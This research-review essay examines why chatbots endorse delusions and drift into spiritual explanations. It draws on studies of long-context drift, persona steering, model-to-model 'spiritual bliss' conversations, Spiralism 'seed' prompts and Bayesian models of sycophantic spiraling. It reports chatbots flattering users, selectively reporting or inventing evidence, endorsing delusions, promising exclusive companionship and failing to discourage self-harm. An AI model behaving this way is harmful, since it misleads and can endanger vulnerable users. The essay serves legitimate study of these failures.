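When a chatbot tells a user it can't identify the cause, its answer is close to "none of the above." That answer seems harder to maintain than a definite one, even for a model that maintains definite answers well. A user who keeps proposing theories ("could it be trauma? could it be my mother?") would put the chatbot under the same kind of pressure as the test by Guo and colleagues. They did not test a user who only repeats "but why?" without proposing a theory.

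Losses of this kind can occur without a long context. The model may give in to each new suggestion, as in the calculation with the 15% risk, and once it has given in, it may build on the answer it accepted. Chatbots also don't always become more agreeable over time. In the audit of AI companions, GPT-4.1 pushed back more as conversations went on.

### Do long conversations cause drift, or does absorption prolong them?

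Chat logs may overstate the danger of long conversations, because people who are already absorbed in a belief talk longer. Suppose a chatbot endorses false beliefs in 30% of its replies to absorbed users and 5% of its replies to everyone else, however long the conversation. If one user in ten is absorbed at turn 5, the overall rate at that turn is 7.5%. If most of the others have left by turn 100 and eight in ten of the remaining users are absorbed, the rate more than triples to 25%, even though no single conversation has drifted. Endorsing a user's belief can also lengthen the conversation by giving them a reason to stay.

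Researchers can avoid much of this by replaying one stretch of conversation with different amounts of earlier text. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using transcripts in the Stanford chat logs from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. They selected windows of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, gave newer models the conversation up to each of the user's messages, and had them write the next reply. Each test used the original transcript, so the new replies never became part of the history. GPT-5.1 then checked the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or failing to discourage self-harm.

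With the short windows, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. That gap overstates the progress, because the researchers had chosen the windows for their bad behavior, and GPT-4o's rate was only 50.3% when they reran it on the same messages. Comparing 50.3% with 15.6% is fairer and still shows a large improvement. Other recent models did worse, including Grok 4.20 at about 70%. GPT-5.4's result also shows that a model can depart from the earlier replies in its context, even when they are full of delusional claims.

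The researchers then added earlier messages from the same conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. GPT-5.4 also endorsed delusions more often and discouraged violence less often as the history grew.

Moore and colleagues checked whether the models were simply copying their earlier bad replies. They controlled for how often the same behavior had appeared in the chatbot's earlier messages, and length still had an effect. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship behavior, such as expressing romantic attachment, by about 6. The added length also lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

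This is the strongest evidence so far that length itself contributes, because the difference can't come from absorbed users choosing to talk longer after the window. But the added text came from earlier in the same spirals, so it may have contained beliefs, plans and a shared fiction that the last 20 messages didn't. The longest tests also draw on fewer conversations, because only windows deep inside a long conversation have 350 earlier messages. To isolate length, researchers would need to add the same amount of ordinary talk, as Jain and colleagues did with their filler.

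OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a later model, and found the same weakness.

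## Why do the explanations so often turn spiritual?

In the constructed conversation about cancelled plans, the chatbot's last reply says that the user's sensitivity is a gift and that the cancellations are preparation for a calling. Chatbots have made similar claims in severe real cases. All 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain metaphysical themes, such as awakening and emergence. Ordinary conversations probably turn spiritual less often. In the large sample of Claude conversations from December 2025, the most common subject of distorted replies was another person's state of mind.

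The spiritual turn may have three causes, and more than one could apply to the same conversation. A model may stop playing the assistant and start playing a mystic. Models' own replies may tend toward spiritual language, and this tendency may build up as each reply responds to earlier ones. Or users may introduce spiritual ideas, and models may go along with them.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside the network for the difference between the default assistant persona and the other characters a model can play. As a model processes text, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. They proceeded in five steps:

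1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer and oracle, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. It also answered them as its normal self.
3. A model grader checked whether each reply really expressed the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies, which left one typical pattern for each role and one for the assistant. (Some roles had two, because full and partial role-play counted separately.)
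5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the assistant's pattern.

Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the other roles

The result is a direction, or axis, in the space of possible activations. Researchers can measure how far along the axis a reply's activations lie, and they can steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the axis while it writes.

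Lu and colleagues also used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, without labeling which pattern was the assistant's. In all three models this direction was similar to the axis, so the axis is not just a product of the subtraction. Roles such as reviewer, evaluator and consultant were at one end, with the assistant close to the extreme. The other end had bards, ghosts and hermits, and in Gemma a prophet.

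#### Pushing a model away from the assistant

To test what the axis does, the researchers told the models to play roles close to the assistant, such as a debugger or a lawyer, and asked them questions like "Who are you?" Normally the models took on the role but still said they were language models. When the researchers pushed them moderately away from the assistant end of the axis, they more often stopped identifying as language models. Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

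Llama and Gemma began to write theatrical, mystical prose when strongly steered. Qwen more often invented a human life, including a birthplace and years of experience, although in one strongly steered reply its debugger said, "I pray to the god of the code."

Lu and colleagues then applied the axis to base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no post-training. They had Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete phrases such as "My job is to", 400 times at each steering strength. When pushed toward the assistant end, the models responded more often as therapists and consultants, and significantly less often as speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose. Models therefore seem to learn the contrast between a helpful professional and a spiritual figure from their training text, before anyone trains them to be assistants.

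Another study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), suggests that post-training widens this contrast. Eight models answered a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, where "alive" means animate and intentional rather than mechanical and indifferent. The models scored below the human average on all four scales, with the largest gap on "alive". The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on that scale, but the post-trained version scored significantly lower. This is only one pair of models, and a questionnaire may not reflect how a model talks about someone's life. But if the default assistant is less likely than most people to treat events as purposeful, a model that stops playing the assistant could become more likely to do so.

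The choice of roles may have made the far end of the axis look more mystical than it is. The list includes oracles, ghosts and egregores (in occult lore, beings formed by a group's thoughts), so the direction from the assistant to the average role points partly toward such figures. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, the end opposite the assistant was flippant, mercurial and bitter, traits that don't seem especially mystical. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of assistant and role-play personas, uses a similar axis as a measuring scale but doesn't treat it as the only one that could represent the assistant.

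#### Do ordinary conversations get that far?

Lu and colleagues next simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 playing the user. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's own nature. This happened in all three models tested, whichever model played the user.

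The replies furthest from the assistant end came after users pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded to know what its existence felt like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful, such as hands that shook during a pottery class. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. This helps to explain the difference, because people who ask a chatbot about their personal problems often disclose something painful and seldom ask for checklists.

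The researchers also tested whether a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest message or on its previous position. They used numerical summaries of each user message's meaning to predict the model's next reply. These summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If each message simply pushed the model from wherever it already was, the messages should have predicted the movement better than the position.

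Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they shape what the user writes next. A user who has just read that they are gifted may ask what the gift is for. But a user who only repeats "but why?" sends almost the same message every time, so by this account the replies should stay at roughly the same point on the axis. Drift away from the assistant is therefore a weak explanation for the calling in the constructed conversation. It better fits conversations in which the user reveals more with each turn or starts to question the chatbot about its own nature.

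There is also a gap in the evidence. The mystical prose appeared when the researchers pushed the activations hard. Natural conversations moved in the same direction, but they need not go as far. In the two emotional conversations that Lu and colleagues describe in detail, the chatbots didn't become mystics. They became exclusive companions, and Qwen promised one user, "I will be with you forever." The nearest thing to a spiritual mission came in a conversation about AI consciousness. The user kept insisting that something more than pattern matching was going on, and Qwen eventually replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." (The capped model, whose activations the researchers kept near the assistant end, was more measured.)

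Distance from the assistant is also a poor guide to which character has replaced it. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gave harmful answers more often. To fill the gap in the evidence, researchers could find the point on the axis where replies start to sound mystical and count how many real conversations pass it.

Coding may not prevent drift for long, either. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of persona drift in very long programming sessions, found substantial drift in some models over a session of 9,643 steps, and some drift in models from more than one developer. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they talked about themselves. This makes the 15-turn coding result less reassuring, but it doesn't show that chatbots start giving spiritual explanations in long coding sessions.

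### When models talk to each other

The clearest cases of chatbots turning spiritual involved no human user. Anthropic reported them in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes how the company tested the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then expressed elaborate gratitude, and by turn 30 most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

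In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript and "eternal" 54 times. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The content resembled Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state a system tends to reach from many starting points. The company said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

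Claude Opus 4 also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though these tests gave it specific tasks or roles. One conversation began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." However, when the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the conversation turned spiritual.

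#### How a small tendency could grow

A common explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tone, and the exaggerations build up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, attribute this idea to the writer Scott Alexander. Alexander discusses it in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, which starts from a similar effect in pictures. An image generator that keeps copying its own output can end up with a grotesque caricature.

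A calculation with invented numbers shows why the other speaker matters. Suppose that every reply from a chatbot makes the spiritual tone of the conversation 10% stronger. After 30 exchanges:

| The other speaker | Change in each exchange | Strength compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy that also adds 10% | × 1.21 | About 300 times |
| A person who neither adds nor subtracts | × 1.10 | About 17 times |
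| A person who reduces it by 10% | × 0.99 | About 0.74 times |

No real tone could grow 300-fold, but the pattern is plausible. A skeptical user can cancel a small tendency in the model, and an enthusiastic one can amplify it as a second copy of the model would. A user who only asks "but why?" neither strengthens nor weakens the tone, so it can still build up, though more slowly. Unlike the persona account, this explanation could account for a spiritual calling even if the user never says anything spiritual.

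A single model can also produce something similar. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that simple prompts that kept a model focused on its own processing led it to describe experiences in the first person. The paper compares these descriptions to the spiritual bliss conversations. However, both started with a model considering its own nature, and someone asking about cancelled dinners has given the model no reason to do that.

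#### Does every model go the same way?

Ko and Geiping's results suggest that different models settle into different end states, and that mysticism is only one of them. They had models debate 20 controversial social and policy topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies ended up distinct from those of other models, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, Grok was the most adversarial, and others leaned toward flattery or agreement. None of the traits they describe is spiritual.

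When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved most toward its partners and Claude Haiku moved least. If another model can change where a conversation ends up, a person who brings in facts from their own life probably can too.

Newer Claude models no longer seem to show the most extreme version. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several models, using 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of each. Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in spiritual bliss 32% of the time, but none did for models from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two copies ended up in a coherent but circular discussion of why they couldn't finish.

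Lopez-Sola and colleagues got a different result in November 2026. They had each of seven models talk to itself five times, for 60 messages each time. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled into the spiritual state. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly didn't. The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's statement about the 4.5 generation.

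Different definitions may account for the conflict. Anthropic looked for endings with long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a model grader that also counted quieter meditative language and compressed symbols, so a calm conversation about stillness could meet their definition without meeting Anthropic's. The two teams also used different prompts, and five conversations per model is a small sample. The studies suggest that the tendency extends beyond one company's models and that developers' choices can change its form.

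#### What this means for conversations with people

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave models the worldview questionnaires with a finished conversation still in the context. The models rated the world as more alive than before, were more likely to endorse the idea that nature is conscious, and were less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations. Models whose conversations had not ended in bliss also rated nature as more conscious, so the spiritual ending wasn't necessary for the change. This result is the most relevant of these to unsupported explanations, because it concerns the models' claims about causes. But the models had just produced 60 messages with no task and no human, and the open-ended instructions probably caused some of the shift.

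The same conversations made several models less likely to answer dangerous scientific questions. A conversation about arithmetic had the same effect on one model, so the spiritual content may not be the reason. Evidently, a model can use mystical language while some of its safeguards still work. But refusing to help with a dangerous chemical is a very different skill from refusing to tell someone that they have a sacred mission, so a model that does the first may still fail at the second.

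These experiments show that spiritual language can arise without a spiritual user, but not how often it arises with people, who usually have a problem to discuss and can close the app at any time. Anthropic's tests, which produced the 13% figure, were somewhat closer to normal use, but they used an automated partner that often tried to provoke bad behavior.

### Spiralism

In 2025, similar language spread among chatbot users. Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and found people posting for, or together with, chatbot characters they said they had "awakened". The posts shared a vocabulary, which Lopez calls Spiralism. "The Spiral" stood for consciousness, growth and the unity of AIs. "Recursion" meant much the same thing, and "the Flame" meant the chatbot's self-awareness. A user and a chatbot formed a "dyad", and the user might be called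 a Flamebearer. Many posts included alchemical symbols.

Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. The increase came several weeks before the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw, so that update can't have started it. Lopez considers a March 27 update the more likely cause. The vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o. Micky Small's story, which includes talk of "spiral time" in the spring of 2025, fits this pattern.

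A connection with GPT-4o is plausible for another reason, which is that Kirgis and colleagues found that in the app it reinforced delusions more than ChatGPT-5 did. But users copied the shared vocabulary from one another, which weakens it as evidence of a common tendency in models. They posted "seeds", which are prompts meant to awaken a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which are files that let a character continue in a new chat. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT-5, and about half produced the expected kind of character. Many people could therefore end up with the same symbols because a few popular prompts contained them.

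One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues similarly asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations and refined it. The chatbot replied that the message had caused "emergent behavior". By then the chatbot was following a script it had written at the user's request, so its mystical replies are weak evidence of how it would have behaved without one.

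Lopez goes further and treats the characters as agents that pursue their own interests, sometimes at the user's expense. But the characters could spread the same way if chatbots continue the text they are given and users share the most striking results. Lopez also had few full transcripts, and people who start forums for awakened AIs are not typical users. The most useful observations are the timing, the link to one model, and the claim that psychosis was the exception among these users.

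### Users who bring spiritual questions

Lopez lists an interest in mysticism or spirituality among the strongest predictors of who had these experiences, along with use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis, and mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury. These are impressions from Reddit accounts, with no comparison group, but they suggest that many of the users were already open to a spiritual explanation of their lives, as Small was.

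People also take such questions to chatbots deliberately. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions in communities about AI, mental health and religion, and describes people using general-purpose chatbots for companionship, help with coping, and reflection on moral, existential and spiritual questions. Part of the appeal is that people can use chatbots at any time, anonymously and without being judged. The paper also reviews earlier research on people who ask chatbots to interpret scripture or answer theological questions, particularly when religious authorities are distant, contested or unavailable.

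For such a user, a spiritual answer isn't necessarily drift. A person who doubts their faith and doesn't want to tell their congregation may have good reason to talk to a chatbot first. Huang and colleagues also see risks, including that chatbots may replace existing moral or spiritual authorities. They also identify a tension between validating a person and validating a delusion. Their study is qualitative and does not aim to be representative, so it can't show how many users have spiritual questions or how often the chatbot mentions a spiritual cause first.

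Models may avoid disagreeing with users who have brought up spirituality, which could help explain the 38% rate of sycophancy in conversations about spirituality in Anthropic's study of personal guidance. A model that has learned to respect people's religions may be less likely to contradict them, and a rater may find a reply like "that was not a sign from God" rude. This explanation is an inference, because the 38% figure doesn't separate respect for a religion from flattery about the user's own importance. Neither Anthropic's study nor the one by Huang and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to contradict a religious belief.

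The worldview study offers some indirect evidence that models are adapting to the user. The models' default answers described the world as less alive and intentional than people's answers do, so spiritual agreement doesn't match those defaults. Short prompts also changed the answers. The single sentence "You are a philosopher." moved them toward a view of reality as spiritual, and a contemplative prompt of 171 words raised the models' scores on "alive". A user's talk of signs and callings could plausibly have a similar effect.

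### Which explanation fits best?

User demand is the simplest explanation for many of the known cases. When someone announces that they are a prophet and the chatbot agrees, ordinary sycophancy is enough to explain it. Demand can't explain why two copies of Claude end up writing about eternity, and it doesn't fit well when users never mentioned anything spiritual. Small says she was one of those users, although her interest in New Age ideas may have shown in her screenwriting. A spiritual tendency in the models' own output fits these cases better, at least for the models of 2025. The persona account has the most detailed measurements, but evidence linking a distant position on the axis to mystical explanations in real conversations is still missing.

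An experiment could distinguish between the three accounts. Researchers could start many conversations with the same practical problem, such as the cancelled plans, and vary what the simulated user adds. One user would only repeat "but why?", another would disclose more distress at every turn, and a third would mention once that things happen for a reason. If only the third user received spiritual explanations, demand would be the likely cause. If the distressed user also received them, but only when the replies had moved far from the assistant end of the axis, that would support the persona account. If even "but why?" led to talk of a calling, more often at turn 30 than at turn 5, the models' own output would be the best explanation.

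## Why do people come to believe the explanations?

Some users may dismiss a chatbot's claim that their cancelled plans are preparation for a calling, but others come to believe such explanations. The best-known account of how this happens is a feedback loop in which the user's belief shapes the chatbot's reply, the reply strengthens the belief, and the user puts the stronger belief into the next message. Dohnány and colleagues call this a "technological folie à deux", after a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The name is partly figurative because, as Nielsen and Osler point out, the classic diagnosis involves a psychotic person who passes a delusion to someone close to them, and a chatbot is not psychotic.

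People also judge chatbots in ways that work fairly well with other people. Dohnány and colleagues note that listeners can usually judge how far to trust a claim partly from the speaker's confidence, but chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. Dupré (2026), in the *Futurism* article *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, describes a similar account proposed by psychiatrists in London and Germany, called the "amplification spiral". In their account, chatbots mirror the way a user talks, personalize their replies and avoid contradicting the user, and the mirroring builds trust much as it does between people.

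### Counting agreement as evidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a parent envied them as a child, which is odds of 1 to 19. They suggest this to a chatbot, and it agrees. They assume the chatbot is three times as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false, so they multiply the odds by three, and they do so again each time it agrees.

| Agreeing replies | Odds that the idea is true | The user's confidence |
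|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |

The user is right to multiply the odds after each reply, but three is the wrong factor. A chatbot that always agrees is equally likely to agree with a true idea and a false one, so the factor should be one and the user should still be at 5%. If the chatbot agrees with 90% of true ideas and 80% of false ones, five agreeing replies justify a rise to only about 9%.

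The second mistake in the table is counting the five replies as separate evidence. They all come from the same model, working from the same one-sided story. Even if the first agreement justified a factor of three, the other four mostly repeat it, so the user's estimate should stop near 14%.

### A model in which ideal reasoners spiral

It would be natural to blame the user's poor reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a paper from MIT and the University of Washington, asked whether someone who reasons perfectly would be safe. They simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

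1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
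4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The user starts undecided, giving each answer a 50% chance. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Each report for the false answer multiplies the user's odds on it by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each report for the true answer divides them by the same amount. The user therefore reaches the 99% threshold once the chatbot has given 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one.

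These spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they happened in half of the conversations with a completely sycophantic one, because it reinforced whichever opinion the user voiced early on. The rate rose significantly even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but it did so less often than the sycophantic one at every level, so invented evidence alone doesn't account for the spirals.

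The rate of spiraling in this model never rises far above half, and Chandra and colleagues report that it falls when users start out more confident of the truth. The United Nations University article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* is therefore wrong to describe the spiral as "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism".

#### A chatbot that states only truths

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from inventing anything, though it could still choose which of its two facts to report. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy.

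Suppose the user voices the false opinion. An impartial chatbot will report a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot chooses between two facts, so it can report a supporting one whenever at least one of them supports the opinion, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). As long as the user keeps voicing that opinion, most of what they hear will favor it, and all of it will be true. A chatbot could do the same with a person's own history by mentioning every party they left early and none that they enjoyed.

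#### A user who knows about sycophancy

In another version, the user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how often it does so, and estimates this along with the answer to the question as the conversation goes on. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the rate of spirals fell because the user noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, which is roughly where their informed user starts to notice the pattern.

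Combining the two measures did not remove the effect either. An informed user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that stated only truths than to one that invented evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

The remaining risk is small, however. An undecided user who understands the chatbot's methods will become 99% sure of the false answer in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. This limit follows from the rules of probability alone. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very small increase in risk is dangerous when chatbots have so many users, but in this model, knowing about sycophancy greatly reduces the risk to any one person.

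#### How far it applies to real people

The user is "ideal" only in how they calculate. The uninformed user wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial, which is the same mistake that is behind the factor of three in the table. The paper shows that good reasoning doesn't protect someone from a false assumption about their source.

Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. In some respects real people are better off, because unlike the simulated user they can ask a friend, look something up or lose interest. The simulated chatbot also never proposes an idea of its own, so the model suits a user who brings a theory and wants support for it. It barely applies to the user in the constructed conversation, who had no theory and only asked "but why?".

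In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a closely related mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence that fitted the true rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot answers with 8, 10, 12, the sequence fits both rules, so it can't reveal the mistake.

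| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm guesses. A fifth group of participants used a chatbot instructed to praise them but not told which numbers to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the flattery.

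Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the experiment took about five minutes and that participants had no personal stake in a rule about even numbers. A number rule also has a correct answer, which a single counterexample can point to. Someone wondering whether a parent envied them may never find such clear evidence.

### Explanations that would fit anyone

An explanation can also feel accurate because it would fit almost everyone. In 1949 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, what he presented as their individual results. They all received the same text, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book. It included lines like "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 on average.

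In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people received fictitious predictions about their own behavior and rated those attributed to AI as highly believable. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the ones based on astrology and personality. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people found fictitious predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful when they were positive. A vague, flattering explanation, such as that someone has a rare sensitivity others fail to appreciate, should therefore be especially convincing.

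These were single predictions, not conversations. The only evidence on conversations is an interpretation of what people post online. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) studied Chinese users who have the chatbot DeepSeek tell their fortunes. It attributes their reports of "scarily" accurate readings largely to Forer's effect and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. It adds that people are more likely to post about a striking success than a dull failure.

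Unlike Forer's text, a chatbot's explanations can include details the user has supplied. A sentence about last Friday's dinner and a fear of judgment sounds specific, but the only specific part is the dinner, which the user mentioned. Researchers could test this by taking explanations a chatbot wrote for someone else with a similar problem, swapping in the reader's details, and asking whether the reader finds them as accurate as explanations written for them.

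### Asking why, over and over

In psychology, rumination means dwelling repeatedly on one's distress and its causes. In experiments that Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and colleagues ran in the 1990s, some people spent eight minutes thinking about their feelings and why they felt that way, while others thought about neutral things. Focusing on themselves made participants who were already low feel worse, but it had little effect on those who were not. Low participants who ruminated also explained their problems more pessimistically and thought of less effective solutions, even though they tended to feel they were gaining insight.

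That feeling of insight could keep someone asking "but why?" long after the answers have stopped helping. A person who ruminates alone eventually runs out of new causes to consider, but a chatbot can always suggest another. Friends can also keep each other ruminating. Chandra and colleagues mention research on "co-rumination", in which adolescents repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

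With chatbots, this is still mostly an analogy, because no experiment appears to have compared how much people ruminate with and without one. Some users do describe ruminating more with a chatbot, however. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One said the chatbot enabled her overthinking about situations that she "probably could have just moved on" from a lot faster. Another said that the chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a conversation with a human therapist then resolved the problem. The second account suggests that asking questions is not always safer than offering explanations.

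### Memories that someone else suggested

In turn 6 of the constructed conversation, the chatbot tells the user that they have buried a childhood memory. In the 1980s and 1990s, some American therapists similarly told patients that their symptoms pointed to forgotten abuse, and tried to recover the memories with hypnosis or guided imagination. In a Missouri case that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has described, a church counselor helped a young woman to "remember" that her father had raped her for years and made her pregnant. A medical examination later showed that she was a virgin and had never been pregnant.

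Child abuse is common, and people who have forgotten a real event can later remember it. But the therapists were wrong to treat a symptom with many possible causes as evidence of one particular event. In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell showed that a suggestion can become a memory. They gave 24 people four stories about their childhood, including an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter came to remember the invented event at least in part.

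Chatbots can distort memories too, at least of recent events. In 2024, Samantha Chan and colleagues at MIT showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then asked some of them questions about it, including misleading ones. People questioned by a chatbot that affirmed their wrong answers formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned. Misremembering a video is quite different from falsely remembering one's own childhood, and researchers do not seem to have tested whether chatbots can cause the latter. A therapist also had authority and months of appointments, while a chatbot is available every night and may store the supposed event in its memory.

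### From practical help to personal reliance

Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed started with practical tasks, such as schoolwork or planning. Over time they began asking about relationships and their own feelings, often without noticing the change. One said she realized it only when she wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Eight participants also kept diaries for four weeks, and their sessions lasted from 15 minutes to four hours.

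Many had turned to a chatbot because therapy cost too much or because they didn't want to burden their friends. Several called the chatbot a "yes-man", and many had instructed it not to flatter them. Its approval still appealed to some of them, and one said she could easily have been drawn in if she had been in a worse state. These users had to correct for the chatbot's bias while upset, whereas the informed user in the MIT model estimates that bias perfectly and corrects for it at every step.

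The nine people in a Stanford study had gone much further. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, recruited them from an online community for people who had been through delusional spirals. They described working with a chatbot on physics, cryptography or metaphysics, and some came to believe they had a mission. One said that the chatbot exploits what a person wants most, which is "discovery and visibility and validation." They also described rejecting their families' concerns. One participant later concluded, "I was just wrong", while another intended to keep using chatbots because they were so useful for work.

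These accounts suggest that the explanations seemed true and also met a need. Someone in what one participant called a "midlife crisis" may badly want to have discovered something. But members of the same support community hear each other's stories and may come to describe their own in similar terms.

### Who is most vulnerable?

Dohnány and colleagues expect people with some mental health conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. In the earlier arithmetic, they might treat an agreeing reply as ten times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false, and two such replies would raise their confidence in it from 5% to 84%. Social anxiety could raise the risk in a different way, because a chatbot can't reject anyone and so makes it easier to avoid people.

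Isolation removes the people who might disagree. If the person at 93% in the table had a friend who doubted the explanation, and gave that doubt as much weight as one of the chatbot's replies, a single conversation with the friend would bring them back to 81%.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed an early collection of 185 accounts of harm submitted to the Human Line Project, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions.

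An earlier psychiatric diagnosis was mentioned in 32.4% of the accounts, and a psychotic disorder in 5.9%. The first figure is probably too low because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. Only 8.9% of their accounts mentioned one, compared with 54.7% of the first-hand accounts. Even among the first-hand accounts, only 8.4% mentioned a psychotic disorder. Most people who reported harm had apparently never been diagnosed with one, although some may have had an undiagnosed illness.

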